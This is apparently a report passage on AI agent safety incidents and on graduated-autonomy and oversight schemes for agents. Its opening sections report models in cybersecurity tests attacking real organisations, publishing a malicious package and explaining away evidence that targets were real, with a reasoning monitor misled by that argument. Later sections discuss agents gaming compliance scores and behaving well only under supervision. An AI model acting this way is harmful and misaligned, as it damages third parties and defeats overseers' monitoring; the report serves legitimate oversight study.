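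OpenAI's evidence that these measures work comes mostly from replaying the incident. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, using the instructions and harness from its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the monitoring estimate has the same weakness as OpenAI's earlier replay, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June people received an alert but let the test continue.

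The evidence from real use is less encouraging. The 20 September incident, in which a model reached the internet, happened only 25 days after OpenAI published its report, so the corrective actions had not eliminated this kind of failure. OpenAI had said in August that some workloads still needed upgrades, so the recurrence alone doesn't show whether a finished control failed or an unfinished one was missing, and the two would need different repairs. The 35-second stop control that OpenAI built afterwards should shorten an escape but won't prevent one.

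A quiet period after a fix is also hard to interpret. In the quiet weeks after OpenAI restored access to the long-running model that had posted to GitHub, it adjusted the new controls to interrupt less often, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Those weeks therefore cover more than one version of the safeguards.

### Anthropic's test environments

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three among 141,006 test runs. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models attacked real organisations while looking for a piece of hidden information. The most serious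 case exposed several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented this, including testing every network connection beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading the records afterwards. It also failed to tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

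The total of 141,006 runs is a rare published denominator, but the rate depends on whether incidents or runs are counted. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which were attempts at the same test and hit the same target. The rate is therefore about one in 47,000 counting incidents, or one in 23,500 counting runs. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR, in a set of runs that the search had overlooked.

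Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of doing so.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. Its later assessment found two faults in the models as well: a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a task. Researchers tested Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, by restarting it from points in the original run and editing what it saw. Clearer evidence that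 the environment was real barely changed its actions until that evidence became unmistakable.

Researchers used the same method to check another case. In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that moment, the model usually carried on, so the original reading was too optimistic.

The new classification matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Anthropic believes that closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but this wouldn't help when an agent needs to be online. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and models from both companies took unauthorised actions. OpenAI notes that the agents had not been told explicitly how they could use that access, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

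Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's wider response. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the response included new rules for outside testers and temporarily moving 150 product engineers to security work.

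Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models behave better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is a clear improvement, but 30% is still high and the test covered only one scenario. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, although more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

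It also replayed the three original incidents through its monitors. The new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode filter would have stopped two of the three incidents. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's argument that everything was simulated. OpenAI's corrective plan may be vulnerable to the same common-cause failure, since it relies heavily on reading models' reasoning. A monitor that also checks where a connection leads would be harder to mislead.

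### What public reports leave out

The known incidents are the ones that somebody looked for and chose to publish. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report, so ranking companies by their published incidents would penalise the ones that look hardest.

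Companies also influence how much outsiders can examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats as the main finding of OpenAI's own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, includes records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

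METR wants independent investigators to reconstruct events and look for root causes. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

Even a thorough investigation of one incident can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't show how much the agent was used overall. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes but not to estimate rates. They call for a shared record that pairs each failure with the amount of use, the software versions, the tools and the permissions involved. Until one exists, the travel company can use the four cases to extend its list of failure modes, for example by adding a live database that the agent can reach by mistake. It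 still has to count its own refunds to find out how often its agent fails.

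## Autonomy tiers: how authority is widened and withdrawn

Once the travel company has counted its booking agent's failures, it can use that record to decide what the agent may do without asking, a practice engineers call graduated autonomy. A new agent might only read bookings. With a good record, it could pay refunds that a supervisor has approved, and later pay small refunds alone. If refunds start going wrong, the company takes that permission back.

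### Scales of autonomy

People were ranking machines by their autonomy long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. As VentureBeat summarises them, the computer narrows the options to a few at level 3, gives the person a limited time to veto its decision at level 6, and informs the person only if it decides to at level 9. The best-known scale today is SAE J3016, for cars. At level 2, the driver must watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. At level 4, the car needs no driver as long as it stays within set conditions, such as one city in good weather. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that defining levels like these allows safety requirements to increase with autonomy.

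*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the agent leaves to its user. The table applies them to an employee using the booking agent.

| Level | User's role | How a refund would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the refund and asks the agent for help with parts of it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the employee can take over any step |
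| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the employee for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one work alone on a simple task. The level of autonomy also doesn't show how much harm an agent could do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy but could do little harm.

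They also suggest a way to measure the level of autonomy an agent can manage. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. This shows the least help the agent needs, but somebody still has to decide what success rate is good enough for real refunds.

A scale only describes how much an agent does alone. To move the booking agent between levels, the company needs a promotion rule that specifies the evidence required, who approves the change and what would reverse it. The error budgets described earlier can serve as a simple promotion rule.

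### The AWS pattern

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, sets out a more detailed rule. For the booking agent, it would work like this:

1. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 on five measures over its last 50 actions. The total is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). Safety includes using only permitted tools, and compliance includes following guardrails and giving reasons before acting.
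2. The total determines the agent's tier, but every new agent starts in the lowest one, however well it did in tests.
3. To move up, the agent must keep its total five points above the bottom of the next tier for a whole window.
4. The agent moves down when its total falls to the bottom of its current tier. It also moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the software detects a prompt injection.

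| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason.

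The agent can't exceed its tier, because a policy gate outside its process checks every tool call. While the agent is on probation, one rule forbids all tools that write, execute or delete. Promotion removes that rule and demotion restores it. The gate also leaves forbidden tools out of the list it gives the model, so the model is unlikely to call them. In an emergency, operators can add one rule that blocks every tool call.

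Every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions must pass a set of tests before release. Some tests contain prompt injections or requests to leak data, and one unauthorised tool call in any of these blocks the release. In production, the system mixes a few invented cases with known answers, called honeypots, into the real work and checks whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order. If the safety score falls below its floor, the system demotes the agent and restores the last stable version.

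When one agent delegates work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. If a T2 booking agent asks a T4 payment agent to pay a large refund, a person still has to approve the refund. Without this rule, the booking agent could get around its limits by asking a more trusted agent to act.

AWS reports no results from any deployment and recommends its own products for building most of the system. It offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, without evidence for them.

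### Testing the pattern with numbers

Suppose the booking agent scores 60 on safety and 100 on every other measure. Its total is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92, which is too low for promotion to T4, the top tier, but high enough for an agent already there to keep full access. Even with a safety score of zero, it would total 80, enough for promotion to T3. Safety therefore needs its own floor. AWS doesn't give a value for it, and if a company set it at 60, an agent in T4 with a safety score of 60 would still keep full access.

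The other measures have no minimum score. If accuracy is the share of actions with the right result, an agent that got seven of its last 50 wrong but was otherwise perfect would total 96.5 and could enter T4. Demotion based on the total can also be slow. If an agent with perfect scores starts getting every action wrong and only its accuracy score drops, its total falls by half a point per action, so it makes 18 mistakes before it leaves the top tier.

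A window of 50 actions is also very short. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 50 actions without a violation show only that the violation rate is probably below 5.8%. A refund takes the booking agent five or six actions, so 50 actions cover about nine refunds. At a thousand refunds a day, the company would process that many in about 13 minutes.

Because the window moves forward with every action, a bad agent also gets many chances to look reliable. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of its actions takes about 240 actions, on average, to complete its first run of 50 clean ones. A longer window would reduce this problem, but the total would react even more slowly to new failures. The company could use a long window for promotion and a short one for demotion.

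### Other promotion rules

Four other designs from 2026 use different rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns a professional's methods from their corrections. *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), fits agents into the planning cycles of project teams. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a cloud provider's network. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's permissions in the same version-controlled files that it reads for its work.

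| Design | Requirements for promotion | Causes of demotion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Few and falling corrections on one skill, plus a person's authorisation | Too many corrections, or inputs unlike earlier ones | A small pilot that didn't test promotion |
| Bara | 3, 5 and then 8 cycles on one type of task, with few errors and no critical ones | A critical error, two cycles with too many errors, or too little capacity for review | No field data |
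| Malik | Five measures above their thresholds for a minimum period | Too many failures in one category of incident, or overall | Production results without raw counts |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision | A severe regression | No data |

AWS gives each agent a single tier, while these designs can set a different level of authority for each kind of work. In an example from Larsen and Moghaddam, a sales agent qualifies leads on its own but only drafts its moves in a contract negotiation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also argues against a single trust score. Its example is a trading agent that has qualified to make small trades in easily sold assets but still can't trade with borrowed money or transfer funds. The travel company could let its agent refund individual travellers without approval and have a supervisor approve group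 refunds.

The main measure in *The Digital Apprentice* is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. An agent can be promoted only if this share is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. Under the formula as written, an agent that needed no corrections in either window can't be promoted, because it hasn't improved. The company could drop the requirement to improve for agents that are already below the limit.

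Weber and Taneja check for promotion in windows that don't overlap, which gives a bad agent fewer chances to be promoted. The agent that breaks a rule 5% of the time would need about 650 actions on average to produce a clean window of 50, compared with 240 for a moving window.

HAIF is much slower. With the two-week cycles Bara uses as an illustration, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. Any team member can demote it at once without formal approval. However long an agent has performed well, HAIF requires a person to review all of its output if errors could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences. Larsen and Moghaddam similarly require approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold. These limits make sense because even a long record is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

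Only Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports results from production. The agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help and cut the time to repair from hours to minutes. They took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or how often agents moved between levels, so the results don't show whether the promotion rule helped. The 90% figure also covers only the kinds of failure that the agents were most likely to handle well.

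The pilot by Weber and Taneja used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, and a language model judged the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers turned a professional's material into structured guidance. The pilot tested whether the guidance improves answers, not whether the agent should be given more authority. Bara describes the numbers of cycles in HAIF as reasoned estimates that still need testing.

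Fast demotion can fail when an agent gets worse gradually. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that raises an agent's authority by one level only after three good observations in a row, but cuts it as soon as the agent's score drops by more than 0.10 in one step. The score, which is at most 1, combines trust, stability and risk. The researchers made each of 100 simulated agents deteriorate over 20 steps and counted the steps in which it had more authority than its score supported.

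This happened in an average of 0.8 of the 20 steps when the decline was sudden, but in 15.9 to 18.9 when it was spread over 5 to 20 steps. In a gradual decline, the score almost never fell far enough in a single step to trigger a demotion. For example, a score that falls from 0.70 to 0.40 in steps of 0.03 never triggers one. A rule that was equally slow in both directions averaged about 10 steps in every case. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger based on the level of the score, but they haven't tested it. The AWS pattern already has such a trigger, which demotes an agent when its total reaches the bottom of its tier. The simulation used invented signals and no real agent, so it shows that the rule has a flaw but not how often it would matter.

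### Objections to relying on a track record

Success on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Suppose 95% of refunds are simple and the booking agent gets 0.1% of those wrong, while the other 5% are complicated and it gets 10% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is only 0.6%. The best solution is to keep a separate record for each type of task and to add stress tests and unusual inputs, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free runs for each type, so if ten customers a day ask for group refunds, the company needs a month to collect enough runs for that type.

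Promotion can also give the agent powers it has never used. In the lowest AWS tier, the booking agent can only read, so its first promotion depends on how well it looks things up, which doesn't show how well it issues refunds. Larsen and Moghaddam avoid this problem by starting each skill in shadow mode, so the company can judge the agent's decisions before delegating them.

A vendor's model update can make the whole record out of date. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, instead demotes an agent automatically when repeated tests or production evidence show that an upgrade has made it worse. Starting again after every update would be safer but may be impractical. With two-week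 cycles, HAIF's first promotion takes six weeks, so an agent whose model changed every month would never get it. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the tests after an update, review more of the agent's work for a while, and restore the old tier only if the new results are as good.

The company may not know that the vendor has changed anything. The AWS release tests start when the company's own engineers make a change, so they could miss an update on the vendor's side. Honeypots provide some protection. Suppose the company adds ten honeypots to each day's thousand refunds, and an update raises the agent's failure rate to 10%. The agent would have a 65% chance of failing at least one honeypot on the first day, but it would also get about 100 real refunds wrong that day.

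Agents and people can also game the scores. Part of the AWS compliance score depends on whether the agent gave reasons before acting, and an agent can meet that requirement with any plausible text. Engineers under pressure to release a product may gradually lower the promotion thresholds, a problem that Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls authority creep. Su recommends several kinds of evidence and random audits. In Su's simulation, a system with such checks and other incentives reduced the share of false claims from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su specified how the simulated agent would respond to incentives, so a real agent might behave differently.

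Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on their success. A company therefore has little reason to expect the prospect of promotion to make an agent more careful.

An agent may follow the rules only while somebody is watching. The booking agent could behave well while a supervisor reads every refund, then take shortcuts once the reviews stop. A longer record doesn't solve this, because the agent earned all of it under supervision. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve riskier actions. The best available response is to use audits and honeypots designed to look like ordinary work, although the agent may still notice them, as it may with tests before release. The company should therefore also keep fixed limits on the most damaging actions, because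 those limits work even if the record is misleading.

Promotion also removes much of the review that produced the evidence. Once the supervisor stops reading every refund, she makes fewer corrections even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that careless reviewing also reduces corrections without reducing mistakes, and they too recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) requires the approval log to show that people are really assessing the requests before a deployment can count as having reached one of its middle tiers. The log should also keep the agent's original decision, since a supervisor's correction can otherwise hide the error.

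After promotion, the company can keep collecting some of this evidence by reviewing a random sample. Bara suggests starting with 20% of the output, or 200 of the travel company's thousand daily refunds. If 14 of the thousand were wrong, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Reviewers also have to stay skilled enough to recognise the error, so HAIF has teams regularly do some of the work without AI. Bara admits that teams under pressure, which most need this practice and the planted errors, may drop them first.

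## Matching an agent's autonomy to the strength of its checks

Promotion rules widen an agent's authority when its record is good, but the same record can justify different amounts of authority for different actions. The travel company can ignore the errors if the booking agent gets 1% of its greetings wrong, but if the agent sends 1% of its refunds to the wrong customer, the company needs to know how many of those errors it would catch and how much the rest would cost.

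Several papers from 2026 arrive at versions of one principle: an agent's authority should depend on the loss that remains after the checks have done their work, and not on the agent's ability alone. The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

expected loss per action = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *S*

Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the checks catch or reverse, and *S* is severity, the average loss from an error that gets through. The company sets a limit in advance and lets the agent act alone only where the expected loss stays below that limit.

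### A reversible and an irreversible action

The table applies this rule to two of the booking agent's actions, using invented figures. A seat hold is easy to reverse because staff can release it any time before it expires. A refund is harder to reverse, since in this example only one customer in five returns money sent by mistake.

| Action | Error rate | Errors caught or reversed | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected loss per action |
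|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat for 24 hours | 5% | 90% | $20 | $0.10 |
| Pay a $240 refund with no check before payment | 1% | 20% | $240 | $1.92 |
| Pay a $240 refund after comparing it with the airline's records | 1% | 95% | $240 | $0.12 |

The agent makes one fifth as many errors with refunds as with holds, yet an unchecked refund has 19 times the expected loss. A company that looked only at ability would let the agent handle refunds on its own before holds. Checking each refund against the airline's records brings the expected loss close to that of a hold, without any change to the model. Capping the size of refunds would also reduce the expected loss by lowering *S*.

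The formula can understate the loss if a check misses costly errors more often than cheap ones. Suppose nine errors in ten cost $10 each and the tenth costs $1,000, and a check catches all the cheap errors and none of the costly ones. Its catch rate is 90% and the average error costs $109, so the formula gives a loss of $10.90 per error, but the true loss is $100 per error. The company should therefore calculate the loss separately for each kind of error and add the results.

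A company should use a pessimistic error rate to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. By the 3/*n* rule, an operations agent with 3,000 clean runs could still fail once in 1,000 runs. If a failure could delete a database worth $1 million and nothing would stop it, the company can't rule out an expected loss of $1,000 per run. It has to limit the damage with backups or block the deletion.

### How much review an agent needs

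Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much review a system needs to reach a given standard. He keeps two success rates apart. Raw success, written *s* here, is the share of outputs that are right before anybody corrects them. Corrected success is the share that are right afterwards. If reviewers check a share *r* of the outputs and fix a share *c* of the errors they see, then

corrected success = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *r*

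Setting corrected success equal to the target and solving for *r* gives the share that reviewers must check:

*r* = (target − *s*) / ((1 − *s*)*c*)

The numerator is the gap between the agent and the target, and the denominator is the most that review could add. The first row of the table is Azevedo's example, and the other rows apply his formula to stricter targets.

| Agent's raw success | Target | Catch rate | Share to review | Success if reviewers check everything |
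|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% | 138% (impossible) | 96.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 98% | 99% | 65% | 77% | 99.3% |

In the second row, no amount of extra staff time would be enough, because the reviewers miss too many errors. Azevedo concludes that the company then shouldn't delegate the task under its current design. It needs a better agent, better reviewers or a way to split the task into easier parts. The last row shows how much review the final percentage point can require. To go from 98% to 99%, reviewers have to fix half of the errors. They catch only 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, so they must check 77% of the outputs.

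The formula assumes that the company chooses outputs for review at random. If the agent's stated confidence or a rule about unusual refunds can pick out the doubtful cases, reviewers can find the same number of errors with less work. The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. In the third row, if they wrongly changed 1% of the correct refunds they checked, the best possible result would fall from 99.5% to 98.6%, below the 99% target.

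### Masking

Suppose the booking agent is right 95% of the time and supervisors correct 80% of its errors, so 99% of customers get the right refund. The agent's accuracy then falls to 90%. The supervisors see more errors, become more careful and correct 90% of them. The agent now makes twice as many errors, but the company's main quality figure, the share of customers who get the right refund, is still 99%.

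Azevedo calls this masking and measures it by dividing corrected success by raw success. In his reconstruction of a 2,400-item software-delivery workflow, the stage with the most masking had a raw success rate of 62% and a corrected rate of 90%, a ratio of 1.45. In his simulations, a policy based only on corrected success granted 36% too much authority.

Masking is most dangerous when a company uses the corrected figure to decide whether to remove the correction. If the travel company stopped the reviews because it saw 99%, one refund in ten would be wrong. Azevedo therefore wants companies to base authority on raw success. This is compatible with the residual-loss rule, which gives credit for checks, if the company measures *e* and *c* separately. It can then use the corrected rate to decide whether to give the agent more work behind the same check, but it has to use the raw rate if the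 promotion would remove the check.

Both numbers are hard to measure. To measure raw success, the company has to save the agent's decisions before anyone changes them and find out which were right. The catch rate is harder still, because reviewers can't report the errors they miss. Azevedo notes that estimates of it come from the errors reviewers did see, which may not be representative, and that reviewers' standards can drift. Planting known errors gives a more direct estimate.

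### How long an agent can run alone

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can work before quality falls below the target and a person has to step in. Azevedo subtracts the target and a penalty for complexity from the best quality the system can reach, then divides the result by the rate at which quality declines.

For the software workflow, the best reachable quality was about 0.86 and the target was 0.75. The penalty depends on how unpredictable the workflow is, measured in bits. This one had 2.3 bits, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely routes, and each bit cost about 0.02 in quality. With quality falling by 0.012 per period, the system could run alone for

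(0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) / 0.012 ≈ 5.3 periods

If the target were 0.80, the system could run for little more than one period. A small change in the required quality can therefore remove most of the time an agent can run on its own. In the simulations, the formula gave times about 20% too long, so a company using it should step in earlier than the calculated time.

### What the model leaves out

The review formula is simple algebra, so its accuracy depends on its inputs. Other parts of the model depend on debatable modeling choices. To decide how to spread work across tasks, Azevedo assumes that the cost of oversight grows with the square of the amount of delegated work. Under that assumption, the agent should get the most work on tasks where it succeeds 75% of the time, and less than a third as much on tasks where it succeeds 99% of the time. This makes some sense as advice on where to send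 reviewers, who would find few errors in the second group, but it seems backwards as advice on what to delegate. Azevedo acknowledges that a linear cost would produce a different allocation.

The model also has no term for severity, so it treats a greeting and a refund with the same success rate alike. The company can account for severity when it sets the target. If it accepts an average loss of *L* per action and an uncaught error costs *S*, the target is 1 − *L*/*S*. With *L* = $1, the target is 95% for a seat hold that could cost $20 and 99.6% for a $240 refund. At the error rates in the first table, and leaving the other checks aside, holds would need no review. Reviewers would have to check 73% of refunds if they caught 80% of errors, even though the agent makes errors less often on refunds than on holds.

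The evidence for the model is mostly synthetic. Azevedo, an independent researcher, wrote both the theory and the simulator, and the simulator uses the theory's assumptions. Their close match (a gap of at most 0.002 in one set of 28 conditions) shows that the algebra and the code agree, but it doesn't show that real agents behave this way. Azevedo acknowledges that the simulated agents don't adapt to their reviewers, that the catch rate is fixed, and that he didn't compare his method with strong alternatives.

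In one of his more surprising results, a shortage of review capacity lowered quality by 0.106 in the simulations, while correlated errors lowered it by only 0.008. But the simulated reviewer catches a fixed share of errors whatever their cause, so the simulations couldn't show the damage from common-cause failure between agent and reviewer.

### Other ways to set the limit

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) bases an agent's autonomy on how sure the company is that an action is allowed. It defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent understands the task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and has the authority to act. The agent asks a person about actions at the edge of the envelope, and hands over the task or does nothing when an action falls outside it.

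One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it must not buy a ticket without approval. These limits also have to cover sequences of actions, since a company may allow someone to draft a payment or approve one but forbid the same person from doing both.

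Software can't always be certain that the four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb let the agent act only if the probability that they all hold is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. They don't give a formula for the threshold, but the residual-loss rule suggests one. If a wrong action costs *S* and the company accepts a loss of *L*, the agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − *L*/*S*, which is again 95% for the hold and 99.6% for the refund. A trustworthy probability is hard to get. Agents' own confidence often doesn't distinguish their good answers from their bad ones, and confirming a confidence of 99.6% would take about 720 similar cases without an error.

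Financial regulation suggests a different limit on autonomy. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that a bank can defend an agent's authority only as far as it has kept enough evidence to explain and reconstruct the agent's decisions. He calls any shortfall the Verifiability Gap. In his experiment on credit data, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, so an auditor with only the updated model couldn't reproduce the earlier refusal.

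This ceiling can contradict the residual-loss rule. A lending agent that makes very few costly errors might still have to stay in an advisory role because the bank can't show why a particular applicant was refused. Conversely, Han reports a system whose decisions were perfectly reproducible even though it had stopped distinguishing between applicants. The bank can store its own records as evidence, but it can't preserve a model that the vendor replaces. Keeping evidence also costs money and slows the system, which Han calls the verifiability tax. A refund agent would probably need less evidence than a lending agent, but customers who dispute a refusal also deserve a reason.

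Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, treats autonomy in software development as drawing on budgets of money, risk and human attention. His control rule selects the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting computing costs, expected losses from failures and the time people spend on clarification and review. Security rules apply regardless of the result. An agent could therefore have an acceptable expected loss because supervisors check nearly everything, and still be a poor choice because they have no time left for other work. Each company has to choose how heavily to weigh the three budgets, and Bhati offers no values.

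*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes verification a condition of delegating a task. If nobody can check the result precisely, the delegator should split the task until each part can be checked by a test, a proof or some other means. If a part fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent when the part is reversible, but must stop or call a person when it is irreversible and important. Splitting also carries a risk, because parts that pass separately can still do harm together, as with the calendar agent.

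Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents with a strong reputation should get more autonomy and less monitoring. They warn that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Less monitoring also produces less new evidence, so an agent may keep its reputation after its performance declines.

An agent's authority can also become excessive because conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to current conditions. Tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid after a crash, but they no longer help much in predicting how it will trade. The proposed system would then limit the agent to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. It also numbers each change in authority, so an order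 approved under version 41 can't go through if it is still queued when version 42 changes the limits.

For the travel company, the equivalent event might be an outage in the airline's records. The comparison before payment would stop working, and the expected loss on each refund would rise from $0.12 to $1.92, even though the agent made no more errors than before. The harness should then require approval for new refunds and recheck those already waiting. The researcher who developed the design tested it only with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and does not claim that it prevents harm in general.

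The Princeton group puts more weight on the agent itself and wants higher minimum scores for unattended agents, because they have no reviewer to catch their errors. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. The residual-loss rule would allow that agent to work unattended behind a strong enough automatic check. That is reasonable for seat holds, but the stricter view is safer for costly actions because an agent that rarely errs still offers some protection when the check fails.

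### Has anyone tested the principle?

None of these works shows that matching authority to residual loss leads to fewer or smaller losses in real use. Azevedo used simulations and one reconstructed workflow. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework with ideas for benchmarks, and Bhati combines other people's findings. Han ran four studies of how banks lose the ability to reproduce decisions, but left others to test the proposition that this ability limits authority. The case for the principle therefore rests on its logic and on evidence about its separate parts, such as how often reviewers miss errors.

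The travel company could test this directly by dividing its types of refund at random into two groups. It would set the agent's authority by its success rate in one group and by its estimated residual loss in the other, then compare losses and staff hours over several months. Auditors who didn't know which group a refund belonged to would have to find the errors. The test would show little about rare disasters, but it could show whether estimating catch rates and severities is worth the extra work for ordinary errors.

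### Objections

The catch rate is hardest to know for the errors that matter most, because companies measure it with errors they have already seen. Suppose a check catches 95% of known errors but none of a new kind, and the new kind makes up a tenth of all errors. Then 14.5% of errors get through, almost three times the estimated 5%. The share would be higher still if an agent deliberately avoided the check. Companies therefore have good reason to assume a low catch rate for unfamiliar tasks and to rely more on limiting severity. For example, a payment service that rejects refunds above $500 will block them even if nobody anticipated the error that caused them.

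A strong check can also make people careless. Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of wrong refunds, and the company adds an automatic check that catches 90%. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 98%. But the supervisor might relax because she knows software has already checked each refund. If she then caught only 30%, the combined rate would be 93%. That is still better than the supervisor's original 80%, but the company could lose the benefit if it raised the agent's refund limit because it expected 98%.

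| | Combined catch rate | Typical refund | Expected loss at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 80% | $240 | $0.48 |
| What the company expects after adding the check | 98% | $1,000 | $0.20 |
| What it gets | 93% | $1,000 | $0.70 |

The new check works, but the company loses more per refund than before. To avoid this, after adding a check the company should measure again what share of errors all its checks catch together, and only then give the agent more authority.

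Competition creates a different problem, because a company may save money by skipping checks while other people bear the losses. In the earlier example of a $240 refund, a check that cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.05% prevents $2.28 of expected loss, so it is well worth $0.50 per refund. But if customers bear $200 of each error, the check saves the company only $0.38, which is less than it costs, and a rival that drops it can charge less. The rival would also do better on Bhati's ratio of verification costs to generation costs, which is why Bhati warns that a low ratio can be a sign of skipped tests.

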